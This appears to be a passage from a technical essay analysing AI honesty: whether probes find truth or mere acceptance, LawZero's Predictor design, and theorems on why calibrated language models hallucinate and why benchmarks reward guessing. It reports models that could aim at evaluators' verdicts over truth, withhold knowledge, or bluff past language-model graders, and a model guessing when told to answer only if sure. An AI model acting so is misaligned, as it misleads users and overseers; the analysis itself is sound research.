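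A probe meant to find a network's representation of truth may instead find its representation of what people accept. If the two agree on every example a researcher has, she can't tell which one the probe found. She needs claims on which they differ and for which she knows the answer, such as beliefs that experts once held and later rejected. A probe that passes this test may still not generalise to questions that nobody can answer.

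A learning algorithm that favours honest solutions would also break the tie. Recording truth as ±2 did this in the logistic example, but only because truth was a labelled input that the programmer could rescale. In a large network, she would first have to find it. The tie can also be broken without favouring the honest solution. With both inputs recorded as ±1, the penalty left a single minimum, which gave the true answer a probability of no more than 50%.

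*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) trains a model on evaluations of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. In use, the model is asked for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. This separates the truth from the verdicts of weak evaluators, because the training data contain cases where weaker and stronger evaluators disagree. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so a model that aims at the truth and one that aims at the verdict of the best evaluator in training still get the same scores, and Lemma 1 applies to that pair.

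Better instruments also help by making latent facts observable, as Galle's telescope did, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact of interest. They also simplify the problem by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A system with very different concepts might have no belief that corresponds to the question.

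### LawZero's answer

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a predictor trained to match the posterior. They cite the 2025 version of the proposal. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and LawZero's July 2026 paper.

The July version does not clearly meet the premises of the theorems. No evaluator grades the Predictor's answers. The objective must also have a single minimum that fixes the answer to every question, including questions about latent variables, so an honest Predictor and a simulator could not both reach it. Theorem 5.2 would not apply if engineers found such an objective and the posterior itself separated truth from opinion.

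LawZero's software would record that the evaluator accepted a claim, not that the claim is true. Suppose that half of all claims are true and the evaluator judges 90% of them correctly. A claim it accepts is then 90% likely to be true. Suppose also that an instrument that is right 99% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the evaluator's, indicates that the claim is false. The odds that the claim is true fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 99, a posterior probability of about 8%, even though the evaluator accepted it.

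But the Predictor has to learn how reliable the evaluator and the instrument are, which it can do only from records in which opinion and measurement sometimes disagree. Without such records, the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues found between two agents recurs in the form described earlier, and it is unclear whether the Predictor takes "x is true" to mean more than "people accept x".

Bengio and colleagues expect the intended meaning to get the best score, but they propose testing this. Their tests include comparing the Predictor's answers about a claim with its answers about who made the claim, and checking that paraphrases and translations get the same probability.

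In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said this part of the programme might be hard. He had arguments that the meaning of the latent variables should not drift, but he could not completely rule it out, and he suggested checking their meaning against the one a normal language model would give. This check could catch an unusual meaning, but it would be less useful against one that normal language models share, such as "what people accept".

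To guard against a system withholding knowledge, Bengio would sort its probabilities into "true", "false" and "unknown", and treat "unknown" as unsafe when the question is about harm. Future harm is uncertain, so a "true" or "false" answer may not be available, but one can instead ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies between, say, 90% and 95%, which has a definite answer once the data are fixed.

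The July paper formalizes the idea as epistemic caution, which means avoiding confident answers that the posterior doesn't support. With the tolerance set at 0.1, a failure is a question on which the Predictor reports more than 95% while the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% while the posterior is above 10%. Proposition 4.14 states that the share of users' questions that are failures goes to zero as training continues. In every failure the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, and the paper already assumes that the share of questions on which it is off by any fixed amount goes to zero. The proposition therefore puts the assumption into a more useful form but gives no new reason to believe it.

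Bengio and colleagues add that after any finite amount of training, some rare questions may still get overconfident answers.

Sorting answers by confidence would not have fixed the logistic model, because high confidence is useful only when the objective has the right target. With a threshold of 95%, the model's 84% confidence in the false answer would count as "unknown". But if the penalty is ten times smaller, the minimum gives the false answer 97%, which passes the threshold.

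### Falsehoods learned from true text

Training for the best score can lead a model to state falsehoods even when there is no evaluator to please. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a language model fitted well to text will state falsehoods, or "hallucinate", even if every sentence in the text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

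The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statement removed at random then has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the rest of the collection lacks. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should give a birthday that the full collection lacks.

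A model that gave these unseen birthdays no probability would predict text badly, since a fifth of new statements contain one. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in text, has to spread about 20% of its probability over birthdays it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the correct ones, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones, so nearly 20% of the statements it generates about birthdays will be false.

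Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 1 makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where n is the number of training documents and r is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. For a million documents and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.6 percentage points. If there are a million false statements for every true one, as there may be for lunches, the term before it is only 0.03 points. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 82 points, so this version of the theorem proves nothing about them.

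The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and that the training text has no errors. The second assumption makes the model's task easier, since real text contains errors that a model can copy. The most important assumption, regularity, is that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This fails for a person who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit.

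Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or false statements about facts that occur many times in the training data. Most published articles appear in several places, so the invented references that early chatbots were notorious for need another explanation, such as the model's limited capacity.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala need part of the regularity assumption to keep the size of the training text out of the error term. Without it, the term grows with the number of documents, and their bound becomes vacuous for a large enough collection. The paper also derives new lower bounds to complement theirs. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested experimentally how the rate of falsehoods relates to the share of facts seen once and to miscalibration. They considered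 treating the bound as an equation for predicting that rate, but the coefficients varied significantly with the model and the data.

### Why a lower loss does not help

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to errors of every kind. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one. In the recognition test, half of the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are random errors. The language model's own probabilities supply the answers: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

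error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

Both kinds of recognition mistake lead to errors in writing. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements that make up, say, 10% of real text, a calibrated model must also write statements from the rejected group 10% of the time. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of that 10% must be errors.

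For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this approach gives a bound that works. The 82 points shrink to 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, of which 20% are facts that appear once, a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. The bound can't be improved much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once.

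Training the model better would not avoid the problem, because training drives miscalibration towards zero. Suppose the statements that the model accepts make up 75% of real text, but the model writes them only 70% of the time. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the logarithmic loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss along this adjustment equals the miscalibration, here 0.05. If the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, the slope is zero at a minimum of the loss. A proof that training had reached a minimum would therefore raise the guaranteed minimum rate of falsehoods.

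With unlimited data, the best model would match the source exactly and never produce a false statement, but the theorems are about finite data, in which many facts appear once or not at all.

These falsehoods are not dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. A model that considers all 365 dates equally likely answers honestly whichever date it names, because it considers no other date more probable. Its mistake is stating a guess as a fact. If it reported a probability of 1/365 for the date, it would be both honest and right. LawZero's Predictor reports probabilities for statements it is given, so a lower bound on false statements a model writes does not apply to its answers.

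### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids it. The system answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so the theorem does not rule it out. Developers can move a language model in this direction with further training after it has learned to predict text. GPT-4 became less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after OpenAI trained it this way.

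Most tests discourage a model from saying "I don't know", because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a test, however uncertain the model is. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. In May 2025, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It still guessed, giving three different wrong dates in three attempts.

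Searching the web reduces the number of guesses but not the reward for guessing when a search fails. Kalai and colleagues would instead print a confidence threshold c in each question and deduct c/(1 − c) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than c. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure loses a point. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for hallucination would carry little weight against many tests that reward guessing.

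*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the same case. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes accuracy from avoiding falsehoods. No model will answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining.

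A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader correctly identifies them. Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. If the evaluator from the logistic example used the 90% rule on the disputed claims, the false answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and the true answer would lose 9.
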